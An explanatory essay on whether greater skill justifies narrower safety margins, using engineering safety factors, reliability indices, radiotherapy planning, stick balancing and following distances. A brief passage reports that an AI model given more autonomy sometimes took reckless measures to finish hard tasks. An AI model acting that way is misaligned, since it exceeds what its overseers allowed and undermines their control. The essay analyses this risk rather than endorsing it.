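# Margin of error and skill: can a more capable agent work safely within a narrower tolerance?

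## What do margin of error and skill mean, and what is claimed about them?

A margin of error, as engineers and pilots use the phrase, is the distance that an agent (a person, machine or team) keeps between the point where it means to operate and the point where harm begins. Statisticians use the same phrase for the uncertainty in a survey result. Skill is the ability to keep errors small. A surgeon with steady hands can cut closer to a nerve than one with shaky hands. Engineers have argued for more than a century about how far skill, in general, reduces the margin an agent needs. The question now also bears on artificial intelligence (AI), because developers have begun to give AI systems more freedom and less supervision as the systems improve.

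A novice and a veteran are each driving on a narrow mountain road with a drop on the right. The edge of the asphalt is the *limit*, the point beyond which harm occurs. Both drivers try to keep their right wheels one metre from it, and that metre is their *margin*. The novice's wheels wander by about 30 centimetres to either side of their average position, and the veteran's by about 10. This random variation is called *scatter*, and it is usually measured by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a result from the average. The *tolerance* is the range of acceptable positions, here the strip between the edge and the centre line.

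A steady driver can still make a constant error, called *bias*. If the veteran has just switched to a wider car and misjudges where its right side ends, she may drive 40 centimetres too close to the edge for the whole journey. A *lapse* is a rare error far larger than the driver's usual scatter, such as drifting while asleep for two seconds. *Exposure* is how often a driver takes the road and how dangerous the conditions are, such as once a summer in daylight or every winter night on ice.

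Researchers have measured this kind of scatter in real traffic. *A pooled analysis of on-the-road highway driving studies in actual traffic* (Jongen, Vermeeren and colleagues, 2017) combined nine studies in which 182 people drove a highway circuit at a steady 95 kilometres per hour while instruments recorded the car's position in its lane. The standard deviation of that position averaged 19.6 centimetres when the drivers were sober and 22.1 centimetres after they had drunk enough to come near a common legal limit. Scatter also varied from one sober driver to another, with a standard deviation of 4.3 centimetres, so two sober drivers can easily differ more than one driver does before and after drinking. *Comparing the Driving Skills of Adolescents with Obstructive Sleep Apnea* reports that this sort of scatter correlates highly with leaving the lane and with the risk of an accident. Still,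 a one-metre margin is about five times the scatter of the average sober driver. If the errors follow a bell curve, ordinary weaving would hardly ever carry that driver beyond that margin, and most of the remaining danger would come from bias, lapses and bad conditions.

### Why engineers keep margins

Engineers often express a margin as a ratio. The *safety factor* of a structure is the load it can bear divided by the load its designers expect. The engineering blogger Dr. Drang (2025), in *Factors of safety*, gives the example of a wire rope that breaks at 103,400 pounds and holds up 20,000 pounds, a safety factor of about 5.2. Any factor above 1 would be enough if the designer knew both numbers for certain, but ropes vary in manufacture and wear out in service, and nobody can be sure of the heaviest load a rope will meet.

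In *Safety Factors*, Hansson lists five things the extra strength has to cover: heavier loads than the designer foresaw, weaker materials, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error in the design or calculations. He classes the loads and materials as variability and the rest as uncertainty. The distinction matters for any argument about skill because tests can measure variability and better manufacture can reduce it, but nobody can test for a way of failing nobody has thought of. Dr. Drang cites the Tacoma Narrows bridge, whose engineers did not understand the load it would face, and the Liberty ships, whose steel fractured in a way the profession had not understood. *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) concludes that engineers cannot do without safety factors where a danger has no meaningful probability.

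The factor is therefore nicknamed the "factor of ignorance". In *An Engineer's Alphabet*, Petroski (2011) explains that it has to cover unknown contingencies. He says factors have ranged from barely above 1 in spacecraft, which cannot carry spare weight, to 8 or more in structures such as mid-nineteenth-century railway bridges. The factor also depends on how serious a failure would be, since people tolerate broken pencil leads far more often than they would tolerate burst tyres.

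In *Factor of Safety*, Stromeyer (1914) told an audience of iron and steel makers that engineers had once used the term to mean merely a "measure of our ignorance". He then showed how engineers could use a smaller margin if they knew how much the steel's strength varied. Suppose that ten small influences act on the strength of a piece of steel, each equally likely to strengthen or weaken it. They can combine in 1,024 ways, and all ten weaken the steel in only one of these. An engineer can therefore estimate from a handful of tests how weak the worst piece in about a thousand will be. Stromeyer did this for three lots of steel with the same average strength.

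| Nine test results (tons per square inch) | Average | Worst piece in about a thousand | Margin below the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14½, 14½, 15, 15, 15, 15½, 15½, 16 | 15 | 12½ | 2½ |
| 13, 14, 14, 15, 15, 15, 16, 16, 17 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| 11, 13, 13, 15, 15, 15, 17, 17, 19 | 15 | 5 | 10 |

Stromeyer wanted engineers to look at the scatter as well as the average, which is the same for all three lots. In his example, the steel with half the scatter needs half the margin. American building standards now follow a similar principle. Designers typically multiply the weight of the building itself, which hardly changes, by 1.2, and the weight of people and furniture, which changes a lot, by 1.6.

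But more knowledge does not always justify a thinner margin. To set a safe human dose, toxicologists commonly take a dose that did no harm to animals and divide it by 100, which combines a factor of 10 for the difference between animals and humans with another 10 for differences among humans. In *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, Clausen and Cantwell (2007) quote two toxicologists' view that a smaller factor will do as uncertainty falls, but object that this depends on what the new research finds. If the research shows that humans are much more sensitive to a substance than rats are, the factor should go up.

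The idea of a safety factor also appears in work on AI. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) proposes that developers demonstrate a margin between the current version of a model and a plausible version with dangerous capabilities. The paper also notes that when a large margin is impractical, other industries inspect more often and add controls on the process.

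### What counts as skill

People use "skill" for several abilities. Low scatter is one and low bias is another, and specialists in measurement keep them apart. ISO (1994), the international standards body, uses "precision" for how closely repeated results agree with one another, and "trueness" for how closely their average agrees with the true value. A simple sum joins the two, as *Human decision making anticipates future performance in motor learning* sets out:

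average squared error = bias² + scatter²

The veteran in the unfamiliar wide car has a bias of 40 centimetres and a scatter of 10, which gives a mean squared error of 1,700 square centimetres. The novice has no bias and a scatter of 30, which gives 900. The veteran therefore makes larger errors on average, despite having a third of the novice's scatter.

The participants in that study had to send a puck to a target, and at first they tended to overshoot. On average, they lost this bias within about 20 attempts, while their scatter kept shrinking over the first 100. So learners can correct bias faster than scatter, at least when they see where each puck ends up, but the veteran gets no such feedback until a wheel leaves the road.

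Another ability is correcting quickly. *On-the-road driving performance and driving-related skills in older untreated insomnia patients* attributes performance in the highway test mainly to the time the driver takes to sense a drift and move the wheel, plus the time the car takes to respond. In general, the time between a deviation and its correction is called *feedback delay*. A driver with a short delay may drift as often as anyone else, but her scatter is low because she stops each drift early. Her scatter may increase in fog, when she cannot see a drift begin.

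Skilled people can also make their errors matter less. In the throwing task that *Neuromotor Noise Is Malleable by Amplifying Perceived Errors* discusses, people learned very early in practice to choose throws where a small error hardly changes the result. A skilled driver on the mountain road could likewise use her skill to gain margin, by slowing down before a bend or keeping nearer the centre line.

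All these abilities concern how well an agent does what it set out to do, not whether it set out to do the right thing. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes a flight test in a light twin-engined aircraft during which the examiner simulated a failure of the right engine on the approach to land. The candidate should have worked out from the rudder pedals which engine had lost power. Instead, he assumed it was the left one, which training emphasises, and feathered the left propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the air. This left the aircraft with no useful thrust from either engine, and it hit the ground after a late attempt to restore power. More precise control would not have helped him, because he would still have shut down the wrong engine.

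The same separation applies to AI systems. *Excerpts and Notes on Mythos Model Card* quotes the AI company Anthropic explaining that a more capable model poses a greater risk when it acts on misaligned intentions, meaning aims its developers did not want it to have.

### Two claims about skill and margin

Two claims about skill are easy to confuse. The *fixed-task claim* is that, on a given task in given conditions, a more skilled agent needs less margin to be equally safe. The *practical claim* is that a more skilled agent is therefore safe with the narrower margins it will actually get.

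Stromeyer's steels illustrate the fixed-task claim, which is hard to dispute. The average strength and the accepted failure rate stay the same, and only the scatter changes. By the same reasoning, the veteran, with a third of the novice's scatter, could keep a third of his margin, about 33 centimetres instead of a metre. Ordinary weaving would then take her over the edge no more often than it takes him.

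People rely on the practical claim when they relax a restriction because someone has become good at the job. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* gives an example. The model had proved so reliable in testing and early internal use that the company came to use it broadly, often with "greater affordances and less frequent human-interaction" than earlier models (affordances are roughly the tools and permissions a model has). In the rare cases when it failed, it sometimes took reckless measures to finish a difficult task. The company did not infer that the model was safer overall. Its risk report described Mythos Preview as apparently its best-aligned model to date and also the one that people used most autonomously. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the company's comparison of the model to a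 seasoned mountaineering guide, who might put clients in greater danger than a novice would.

The practical claim does not follow from the fixed-task claim, because the task rarely stays fixed once people notice the skill. Suppose the novice goes over the edge once in 10,000 trips and the veteran once in 100,000. Knowing this, their employer sends the novice out 100 times a year and the veteran 2,000 times. The veteran is then twice as likely to have an accident in a given year, even though she is ten times safer on each trip.

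Harder conditions can cancel out the gain from skill in the same way. In *Driver’s Cognitive Workload and Driving Performance under Traffic Sign Information Exposure*, a study of Chinese highways, non-professional drivers deviated about 1.6 times as far in their lane as experienced ones. The amount of information on the road signs had a larger effect, with the average deviation more than tripling from the lowest level to the highest. An experienced driver who always gets the hardest roads could easily stray further than an ordinary driver on easy ones. Skilled people also create some of the extra difficulty themselves. *Reflecting on what is “skill” in human motor skill learning* lists both greater speed and smaller errors as aims of learning a movement, and driving faster makes a road harder to drive.

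Two parties can also rely on the same margin. The FAA warns of pilots who descend below the permitted minimum on an approach because they believe every procedure contains some margin of error. If the procedure's designers had already reduced that margin because pilots are skilled, the pilot would be counting on room that no longer existed.

Lapses weaken the inference more. Suppose the veteran does cut her margin to 33 centimetres, and both drivers nod off equally rarely, drifting 70 centimetres each time before they wake. The novice, a metre from the edge, will usually stay on the road, but the veteran will go over the edge. Her margin was wide enough for her scatter but not for her lapses, so she is now less safe than the novice.

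The practical claim holds only if lapses also become smaller or rarer as scatter shrinks. That may sometimes happen, since a driver at ease with her car may have more attention to spare. But *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) points out that even highly trained operators remain vulnerable to fatigue and lapses of attention. In structural engineering, Thorburn and MacArthur hold that gross error in design or construction is the greatest risk to public safety, and that too much emphasis on fine adjustments to safety factors disguises it. Stromeyer knew that some steels rich in nitrogen or phosphorus behaved well in the testing machine but then failed in the workshop or later in service. The scatter of nine good test results would have given no warning of this. The blogger surjan notes that the safety factor for aircraft has stayed at 1.5 since the 1930s although engineers'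 models have become more complex, and tentatively suggests that it covers only what nobody can know in advance, though habit might explain the number just as well.

The practical claim also depends on how skill is measured. Jongen and colleagues explain that analysts of the highway test remove the stretches in which the driver overtook another car or met a disturbance in traffic. The figure of 19.6 centimetres therefore describes calm driving, when a margin matters least. A person's skill also varies. After alcohol, 86 of the 182 drivers became worse by more than 2.4 centimetres, and only four improved by that much.

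An average is a poor guide to *reliability*, meaning how consistently and predictably an agent performs. *Driving and Multitasking* treats a single figure for lane deviation as too limited a measure of safety, and records each driver's largest deviation separately. The FAA reports a simulator study that compared airline pilots used to automated flight decks with pilots used to older instruments. In normal manoeuvres flown by hand, the pilots from the automated aircraft deviated somewhat more, though mostly within the official test standards. The gap widened in abnormal manoeuvres, such as a sudden steep descent. An examiner who tested only normal manoeuvres would have found both groups acceptable and learned little about which pilots could manage with less room.

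## How much margin does a given level of skill need?

In Stromeyer's example, steel with half the scatter needed half the margin. Structural engineers now use a more general calculation, in which the load varies as well as the strength. A beam's *capacity* is the load at which it would break. Engineers subtract the actual load from the capacity and estimate how likely the result is to be negative, which would mean the beam fails.

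### The reliability index

Suppose that capacity and load vary independently and that each follows a bell curve, or normal distribution. The difference between them then follows a bell curve too. Its average is the average capacity minus the average load. To find its scatter, engineers add the squares of the two scatters and take the square root, because independent variations partly cancel each other. Dividing the average difference by this combined scatter gives the *reliability index*, usually written β:

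β = (average capacity − average load) / √(capacity scatter² + load scatter²)

*Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012) credits this ratio to Cornell in 1969. Hasofer and Lind extended it in 1974 to failures that depend on many varying quantities.

The index is the number of standard deviations between the average outcome and failure. The chance of failure is the share of the bell curve that lies beyond that distance. Duke University's *Limit State, Reliability Index, and Safety Factors* (2026), a set of course notes, lists the values:

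| Chance of failure | Reliability index |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.28 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.71 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.26 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.75 |

Cutting the chance of failure from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 takes about one more standard deviation of margin, while cutting it from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million takes only half of one. *A Severity-Aware Reliability Index for Risk-Informed Structural Design* (Leblouba, Barakat and Awad, 2025) gives the usual target for ordinary structural components as about 3.5 standard deviations, or a yearly chance of failure of roughly 1 in 10,000.

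Suppose a beam can bear 50 tonnes on average, with a scatter of 4, and its average load is 30 tonnes, with a scatter of 3. The average margin is 20 tonnes and the combined scatter is 5, so the index is 4 and the chance of failure is about 1 in 30,000. If the manufacturer halves the scatter in the beam's strength, the combined scatter falls only to 3.6 tonnes, because the load varies as much as before, and the same safety still needs a margin of 14.4 tonnes. Halving the scatter from one source halves the required margin only if there are no other sources. A surgeon with steadier hands, for example, must still allow for movement from the patient's breathing.

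Harder conditions can also quickly cancel out an improvement. One of Duke University's exercises is to work out how much more consistent the capacity must become if the average load rises by 10% and its scatter by 20%. For the beam above, the scatter in strength would have to fall from 4 tonnes to about 2.3 just to keep the index at 4.

Manufacturers use almost the same measure, called a *process capability index*, to compare the scatter of a factory's output with the tolerance the customer allows. *What is Process Capability?*, a handbook page from the US standards institute NIST, defines one such index, Cpk, as the distance from the average to the nearer limit, divided by three times the standard deviation. Cpk is therefore a third of the reliability index when the limit is fixed and only the output varies. If Cpk is 1, the average is three standard deviations from the nearer limit.

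NIST gives the example of a process with limits at 8 and 20 and a standard deviation of 2. If the average were 14, midway between the limits, Cpk would be 1 and the factory would reject 0.27% of its output. But the average is 16, so Cpk is 0.67. The upper limit is only two standard deviations from the average, and the factory rejects about 2.3% of its output, although the process is just as precise.

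### Two agents with the same index

Agent A has a scatter of 10 and keeps a margin of 30 from a fixed limit. Agent B has a scatter of 3 and keeps a margin of 9. The units could be centimetres and the limit the edge of a road. Both agents have a reliability index of 3, so each crosses the limit in about 0.135% of its actions, or 1 in 740. B has used all of its extra skill to narrow its margin, and on these assumptions it is as safe as A.

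If both agents have a bias of 3 units towards the limit, A has 27 units left, which is 2.7 times its scatter, and its failure rate rises to about 0.35%. B has 6 units left, which is twice its scatter, and its failure rate rises to about 2.3%. The bias makes A between two and three times as likely to fail, and B about 17 times as likely.

Lapses also hurt B more. Suppose there is no bias, but 1 action in 100 is a lapse with a scatter of 30 for either agent. A's margin equals one standard deviation of a lapse, so A crosses the limit in 16% of its lapses. B's margin is less than a third of a standard deviation, so B crosses the limit in 38% of its lapses. Including failures from the other 99 actions, A fails about 0.29% of the time and B about 0.52%.

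| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter | 10 | 3 |
| Margin | 30 | 9 |
| Failure rate with scatter alone | 0.135% | 0.135% |
| Failure rate with a bias of 3 | 0.35% | 2.3% |
| Failure rate with lapses | 0.29% | 0.52% |
| Margin that restores 0.135% despite the bias | 33 | 12 |
| Margin that restores 0.135% despite the lapses | 36 | 33 |

In the last row, where lapses matter, B has less than a third of A's scatter but still needs a margin of 33, nearly as wide as A's 36. This is because almost all of B's remaining failures would come from lapses. If B had kept A's original margin of 30, the bias would have made no practical difference to it, and lapses would have taken it over the limit about 0.16% of the time.

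These results depend on B's bias and lapses being as large as A's. If they had shrunk in proportion to B's scatter, to a bias of 0.9 and lapses with a scatter of 9, the two agents would still fail equally often in every row. The fixed-task claim therefore holds exactly when every kind of error shrinks in the same proportion.

### Bias and scatter in radiotherapy

Hospitals have to set margins of this sort for cancer patients. Doctors outline the tissue that must receive the full dose of radiation, and planners then aim at a slightly larger region in case the tissue is not quite where they expect it. If the margin is too small, part of the target may get too little radiation. If it is too large, healthy organs get too much. A common rule, the van Herk recipe, sets the margin as follows:

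margin = 2.5 × Σ + 0.7 × σ

Here σ is the scatter of the random errors, which differ from one treatment session to the next. Σ is the standard deviation across patients of the systematic errors, which stay the same throughout one patient's treatment. For example, an organ might have been in an unusual position during the planning scan, giving that patient a bias that the staff do not know about.

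The recipe is designed to give every part of the target at least 95% of the prescribed dose in 90% of patients, so one patient in ten may receive less in some part of it. It doesn't account for rotations or changes of shape, so the margin needed may be larger.

Samadi Miandoab, Saramad and Setayeshi (2022) explain in *Target margin design through analyzing a large cohort of clinical log data* that the two errors affect the dose differently. A systematic error shifts the dose the same way at every session, so the same edge of the target gets too little dose each time, and the margin has to be as wide as the shift. The shift can be in any direction in three dimensions. If the errors along each dimension follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, 90% of patients have a total shift of less than 2.5 times that standard deviation, which is where the 2.5 comes from.

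A random error moves the dose one way on Monday and perhaps the other way on Tuesday. Over many sessions this only blurs the edge of the total dose, and that edge was never sharp, because a beam fades out over several millimetres. Arumugam, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing the margin in prostate radiotherapy*, used the full version of the recipe, in which the random part is

1.64 × (√(σ² + 3.2²) − 3.2)

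The 3.2 millimetres is a measure of the natural blur at the beam's edge. A small random error adds little to that blur, and 0.7σ is a convenient approximation of the amount it adds.

If both errors are 2 millimetres, the simple recipe gives 5 millimetres for the systematic part and 1.4 for the random part, a total of 6.4. Halving the random error reduces the margin to 5.7 millimetres, while halving the systematic error reduces it to 3.9. A department with money for only one improvement would do much better to look for the cause of the systematic errors.

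The same imbalance appears in measurements from patients. Schaly, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Setup Error Differences between Conventional and Ultra‐Hypofractionated Whole Pelvis Radiation Therapy*, measured the errors that remained after staff used a scan to position each patient. For the lymph nodes of patients who had 25 sessions, the front-to-back systematic error was 1.65 millimetres and the random error was 1.83. The recipe gave a margin of 5.4 millimetres, and about three quarters of it came from the systematic error, although that was smaller than the random error.

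Scatter costs little here only because many sessions average it out. Some patients in the same trial had just five sessions, and for them Schaly and colleagues counted part of the random error as systematic:

effective Σ² = Σ² + σ² / number of sessions

With systematic and random errors both at 2 millimetres, the margin grows from 6.4 millimetres for a very long course of treatment to 6.7 for five sessions and 7.1 for a single one. In a single session, a random shift does the same damage as a systematic one. Driving is closer to a single session, since a driver who leaves the road once cannot make up for it by keeping well clear of the edge later. The recipe gives random error little weight, which is unsuitable for tasks where one error does the harm.

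The margin also depends on what the hospital wants to guarantee. *4DCT and CBCT based PTV margin in Stereotactic Body Radiotherapy(SBRT)* lists several published recipes, including one by Stroom and colleagues that multiplies the systematic error by 2 instead of 2.5. This recipe is designed to give 95% of the dose to 99% of the target on average, but it doesn't specify the share of patients who will get that coverage. When the systematic and random errors are both 2 millimetres, it gives a margin of 5.4 millimetres, which is 1 millimetre less than the van Herk recipe gives for equally skilled staff.

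The systematic error is also harder to measure. Ono, Yoshimura and colleagues (2021), in *Appropriate margin for planning target volume for breast radiotherapy during deep inspiration*, analysed 309,609 images of patients holding their breath during treatment. With that many images, they could estimate the scatter within a session at between 1.63 and 1.64 millimetres. But the images came from only 25 patients, each with one personal bias, so the systematic error could lie between 0.59 and 1.13 millimetres. Their best estimate of the margin was 3.59 millimetres, but it would be roughly 3.1 with the lowest value for the systematic error and 4.3 with the highest. They also warn that the usual method of calculation overestimates the systematic error because it includes some of the random error, which leads to a wider margin and more radiation for healthy organs such as the heart.

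### The part of the curve that nobody has measured

In the table of reliability indices, the last tenfold improvement in safety takes just half a standard deviation of extra margin. That figure is right only if the errors follow a bell curve all the way out to one in a million. The far ends of a distribution, its *tails*, can have quite a different shape from the middle.

A 2018 University of Illinois lecture abstract compares the bell curve with the Weibull distribution, which engineers use for the strength of brittle materials. Measured in standard deviations, the one-in-a-million weakest piece is almost twice as far below the average in one distribution as in the other. Two materials could therefore have the same average strength and standard deviation, but one could need nearly twice the margin of the other.

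*Annex C*, from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), warns that the results of a reliability analysis can be "very sensitive to the tail" of the distribution. The shape of the tail depends mainly on which type of distribution the analyst picks. When several types fit the data equally well, the committee recommends the one that gives the lowest reliability. Grigoriu, Veneziano and Cornell (1979), in *Probabilistic Modelling as Decision Making*, had already called the choice of distribution type arbitrary, and found the problem worst when designers demand high reliability and have little information.

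More data from the middle of the distribution does not necessarily help in estimating extreme losses. *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models* (2015) uses a record of 2,156 large fire losses in Denmark between 1980 and 1990. For an insurer who has to pay only when a loss exceeds 50 million kroner, the record describes smaller fires very well but contains just seven losses above the threshold.

How much this ignorance matters depends on how failures happen. In *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, Huang, Lam and Liu (2024) studied the chance that the sum of many independent quantities exceeds a high level. When each quantity has a *light tail*, as the bell curve does, the sum usually exceeds that level because many quantities are somewhat high at once. An analyst can estimate that chance fairly well without seeing the most extreme values. When the tails are *heavy*,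 so that extreme values are much more common, the sum usually exceeds the level because a single quantity is enormous.

An analyst whose data contain no such jump will then miss nearly all of the danger. In simulations by Huang and colleagues, a standard method of estimating uncertainty from the data also failed in heavy-tailed cases, sometimes even when there were nearly enough observations to expect one rare event. It gave a wrong answer and greatly understated how wrong the answer might be. A lapse is the same sort of jump, and someone who watched agent B for 50 actions would have a 60% chance of seeing no lapse.

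Even if an agent's errors follow a bell curve exactly, a failure rate estimated from a sample is very uncertain. NIST recommends at least 100 measurements for a capability study and gives a formula for the uncertainty of the result. Suppose 100 measurements put an agent's Cpk at exactly 1, which would mean a failure rate of 0.135%. By that formula, the 95% range for the true Cpk runs from about 0.85 to 1.15, so the failure rate could be anything from about 0.03% to 0.56%. This twentyfold difference is far larger than the difference that lapses made to either agent's failure rate.

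A calculation can also miss the nearest limit. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) describes a system with two components, one that fails at four standard deviations from the average and one that fails at five. When the problem was formulated in one way, a simulation method for rare failures converged on the more distant failure. It put the chance of failure at about 3 in 10 million, when the true chance was about 3 in 100,000.

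Proske and Schmid (2022), in *Comparison of the Collapse Frequency and Failure Probability of Buildings*, collected calculated failure probabilities for buildings from 21 publications and compared them with records of actual collapses. The calculated values ranged from 1 in 10 a year to 1 in 10 billion billion a year. The smallest value is hardly plausible for a real building, since it implies an average of one failure every 10 billion billion years, and the universe is only about 14 billion years old.

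The typical calculation came much closer to the observed rate. Leaving out earthquakes and floods, the median calculated probability was about 1 in 100,000 a year, roughly three times the worldwide collapse rate of 3.3 in a million. So the calculations were on average somewhat cautious, even though an individual figure might mean very little. The comparison is loose because a calculated failure may be damage to a single element that doesn't bring the building down. Proske and Schmid also point out that modern building standards generally leave human error out of their safety concept. Two of the three publications that did calculate human failure reported yearly probabilities between 3 in 10,000 and 9 in 100, far above the median.

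### From failure rate to total harm

The reliability index depends on how often an agent crosses the limit, not how far past it the agent goes. Leblouba and colleagues simulated two structures that each failed about 1% of the time and had nearly equal indices (2.33 and 2.34). The second faced rare extreme loads, and when it failed, the load exceeded its strength by about twice as much as when the first failed.

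The same happens to agents A and B. With scatter alone, A overshoots the limit by about 3 units on average when it fails, and B by less than 1, so B's skill makes its failures milder. With lapses, the average overshoot rises to about 10 units for A and 16 for B. B now fails more often than A (0.52% against 0.29%) and also more badly. If a small overshoot means a scraped wheel and a large one means a fall, the failure rates alone understate the difference between the agents.

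Duke University's notes multiply the chance of failure by the cost of failure to get an expected cost. That is enough for one structure over its lifetime. For an agent that acts again and again, exposure has to come in as well:

total harm = exposure × failure rate × harm per failure

Exposure here is the number of tasks. Dangerous conditions affect the other two factors instead, since they can make failures more frequent and more serious.

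A modest gain in skill can greatly reduce the failure rate. If the margin stays the same and errors follow a bell curve, an agent that cuts its scatter by about a quarter goes from failing once in 100 tasks to once in 1,000. Its employer may then give it more work, as the veteran driver's did, and may also give it more important work.

Suppose the agent used to do 1,000 tasks a year and failed at 10, and each failure cost $1,000, for a yearly harm of $10,000. After the improvement it does 5,000 tasks and fails at only 5, but these tasks matter more and each failure costs $4,000. The yearly harm doubles to $20,000, although the agent fails a tenth as often per task and half as often per year. To keep the harm at $10,000, the employer could give it no more than 2,500 of the more important tasks a year.

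## Can quick correction take the place of a margin?

The failure rates so far were calculated as if every error were final, but an agent can often correct an error before it reaches the limit. A driver who drifts 20 centimetres towards the edge of the road steers back. Engineers call this *feedback control*, in which the agent measures a deviation, acts against it and measures again. Feedback can even maintain an unstable state, such as a stick balanced upright on a fingertip, which starts to fall as soon as it leans. An agent with fast reactions might therefore seem to need hardly any margin.

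### The shortest stick a person can balance

The further a stick leans, the faster it falls, so a small lean grows exponentially. The lean of a falling one-metre stick multiplies by 2.7 about every 0.26 seconds. Shorter sticks fall faster, and a 25-centimetre stick takes half that time.

Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, model the balancer with a rule known as *proportional-derivative control*. The hand pushes partly in proportion to the stick's angle and partly in proportion to how fast that angle is changing. Because of the feedback delay, which they write as τ, the balancer is always reacting to old information:

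angular acceleration now = a × (angle now) − p × (angle τ ago) − d × (angular speed τ ago)

Here a is 3g/2L, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the length of the stick. p and d are the strengths of the two reactions.

The balancer can partly make up for the delay by projecting the old angle forward at the old speed, which means setting p to a and d to aτ. But the stick has also been speeding up in the meantime, and the projection misses the angle it gained that way, roughly ½τ² times its angular acceleration. The push therefore falls short by ½aτ² times the acceleration. Once ½aτ² reaches 1, the shortfall is enough to keep the acceleration going by itself, and no choice of p and d will hold the stick up. Substituting 3g/2L for a gives the limit:

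shortest stick = ¾ × g × τ²

The shortest stick that can be balanced is about 7 centimetres long with a delay of 0.1 seconds, 29 centimetres with 0.2 seconds, and 1.18 metres with 0.4 seconds. Halving the delay reduces the minimum length to a quarter.

Kovacs and colleagues tested this by having 27 people balance a simulated stick on a screen with a computer mouse. To measure each person's delay, they hid the stick for half a second and timed the first correction after it reappeared, which came 0.27 seconds later on average. The computer added 0.12 seconds, and the experimenters then added up to 0.3 seconds more, in steps of 0.05. At each step they looked for the shortest stick that the person could keep within 20 degrees of upright for 20 seconds in at least one of five attempts.

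For 21 of the 27 people, a curve based on the square of the delay fitted the results well. Each curve comes from one person working with different delays, so differences in talent cannot explain the pattern. The longest delays also came last, so practice should have made them easier.

But everyone needed a longer stick than the formula gives. Kovacs and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in how strongly people react. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the shortest stick a person could balance with perfect reactions is about 0.7 metres long. If the reaction to the angle may be 10% too strong or too weak, the stick has to be 1.67 metres long, and with a 50% error it has to be 6.4 metres. Assuming that all the error was in the reaction to the angle, Kovacs and colleagues calculated from each person's results the largest error that person could have been making, which ranged from 3% to 28%.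 So people can get closer to the minimum by reacting more accurately, but with this kind of control only a shorter delay lowers the minimum itself.

The formula also gives only a lower bound on the length of a stick that can be balanced. In *Pole balancing on the fingertip*, Debnath, Chang and colleagues (2024) put the delay for a real stick at 0.23 seconds, which makes the shortest possible stick about 39 centimetres long. Their two balancers used a 57-centimetre stick and still dropped it after an average of 31 and 25 seconds. Both were novices by the paper's definition, which covers anyone who lasts less than four minutes.

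An expert might compensate for the delay by predicting. Someone who keeps track of her recent pushes can work out where the stick is now, not just where it was. Debnath and colleagues build this ability into their model of a balancer. But Nagy, Milton and Insperger (2023), in *Controlling stick balancing on a linear track*, compared simulations with measurements of 31 people balancing a 90-centimetre stick, and found that delayed feedback without prediction matched the measurements better than prediction did. Six of the 31 had practised for many days, so it is not clear that even experienced people rely on prediction in this task.

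Prediction would not remove the problem anyway. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, calculate how much a balancer's corrections must magnify errors in what she sees. For any method of control, the magnification at the worst frequency is at least

e^(delay × growth rate)

where the growth rate is the speed at which the lean would grow if nobody corrected it. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, this is at least 3.2 for a one-metre stick and at least 10 for a 25-centimetre one. At the shortest length that proportional-derivative control can manage, the figure is always 4.1. A perfect predictor could balance a shorter stick, but small errors of vision would then cause even larger swings.

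Where the balancer looks matters too. The figures above assume that she watches a point at least two thirds of the way up the stick. If she can see only a point a third of the way up, the minimum is about six times as large by Leong and Doyle's formula. They suggest that readers try this with an extendable pointer and a cap that blocks the view of the top. Faster reactions would help only a little, because the main problem is that she can't see enough of the stick's motion by watching such a low point.

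### How close a car can follow

Drivers face a simpler version of the problem when they follow another car. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, worked out a safe following distance as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for automated driving that they developed at the company Mobileye. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the distance is

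v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/2b − v₂²/2B

or zero if the result is negative. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v₁ and v₂, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car might still accelerate, at a rate of up to a. After that it brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of no more than B.

The formula describes a worst case in which the front car brakes suddenly and the rear car accelerates as hard as it can for the whole response time before braking. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that the calculation has to assume this acceleration because the rule lets the rear car do anything during the response time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that starts at a safe distance, and brakes as required whenever the gap becomes too short, will never hit the car in front as long as the assumptions hold.

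Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour). The rear car accelerates at no more than 2 metres per second squared and then brakes at 4 or more, and the front car brakes at no more than 8. These rates are illustrative. A plausible response time is 1.5 seconds for a person and 0.2 seconds for a machine.

| Part of the distance (metres) | Response in 1.5 seconds | Response in 0.2 seconds |
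|---|---|---|
| Travelled at the original speed before braking | 45 | 6 |
| Added by accelerating before braking | 2.3 | 0.04 |
| Needed by the rear car to stop once it brakes | 136.1 | 115.5 |
| Subtracted because the front car also needs room to stop | −56.3 | −56.3 |
| Safe following distance | 127 | 65 |

The quicker response saves about 41 metres before braking starts and about 21 metres afterwards, because the car has had less time to speed up. But even a car that responded instantly would need a gap of 56 metres, since it might brake only half as hard as the car in front. If the rear car could also brake at 8 metres per second squared, it would need a gap of only about 8 metres with a response time of 0.2 seconds.

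The car that responds in 0.2 seconds and follows at 65 metres is like agent B, which had used all its skill to narrow its margin. If a sensor fault even once delays its response to 1.5 seconds, it needs 127 metres and has only 65. An equally quick car that had stayed 127 metres back would still have enough room.

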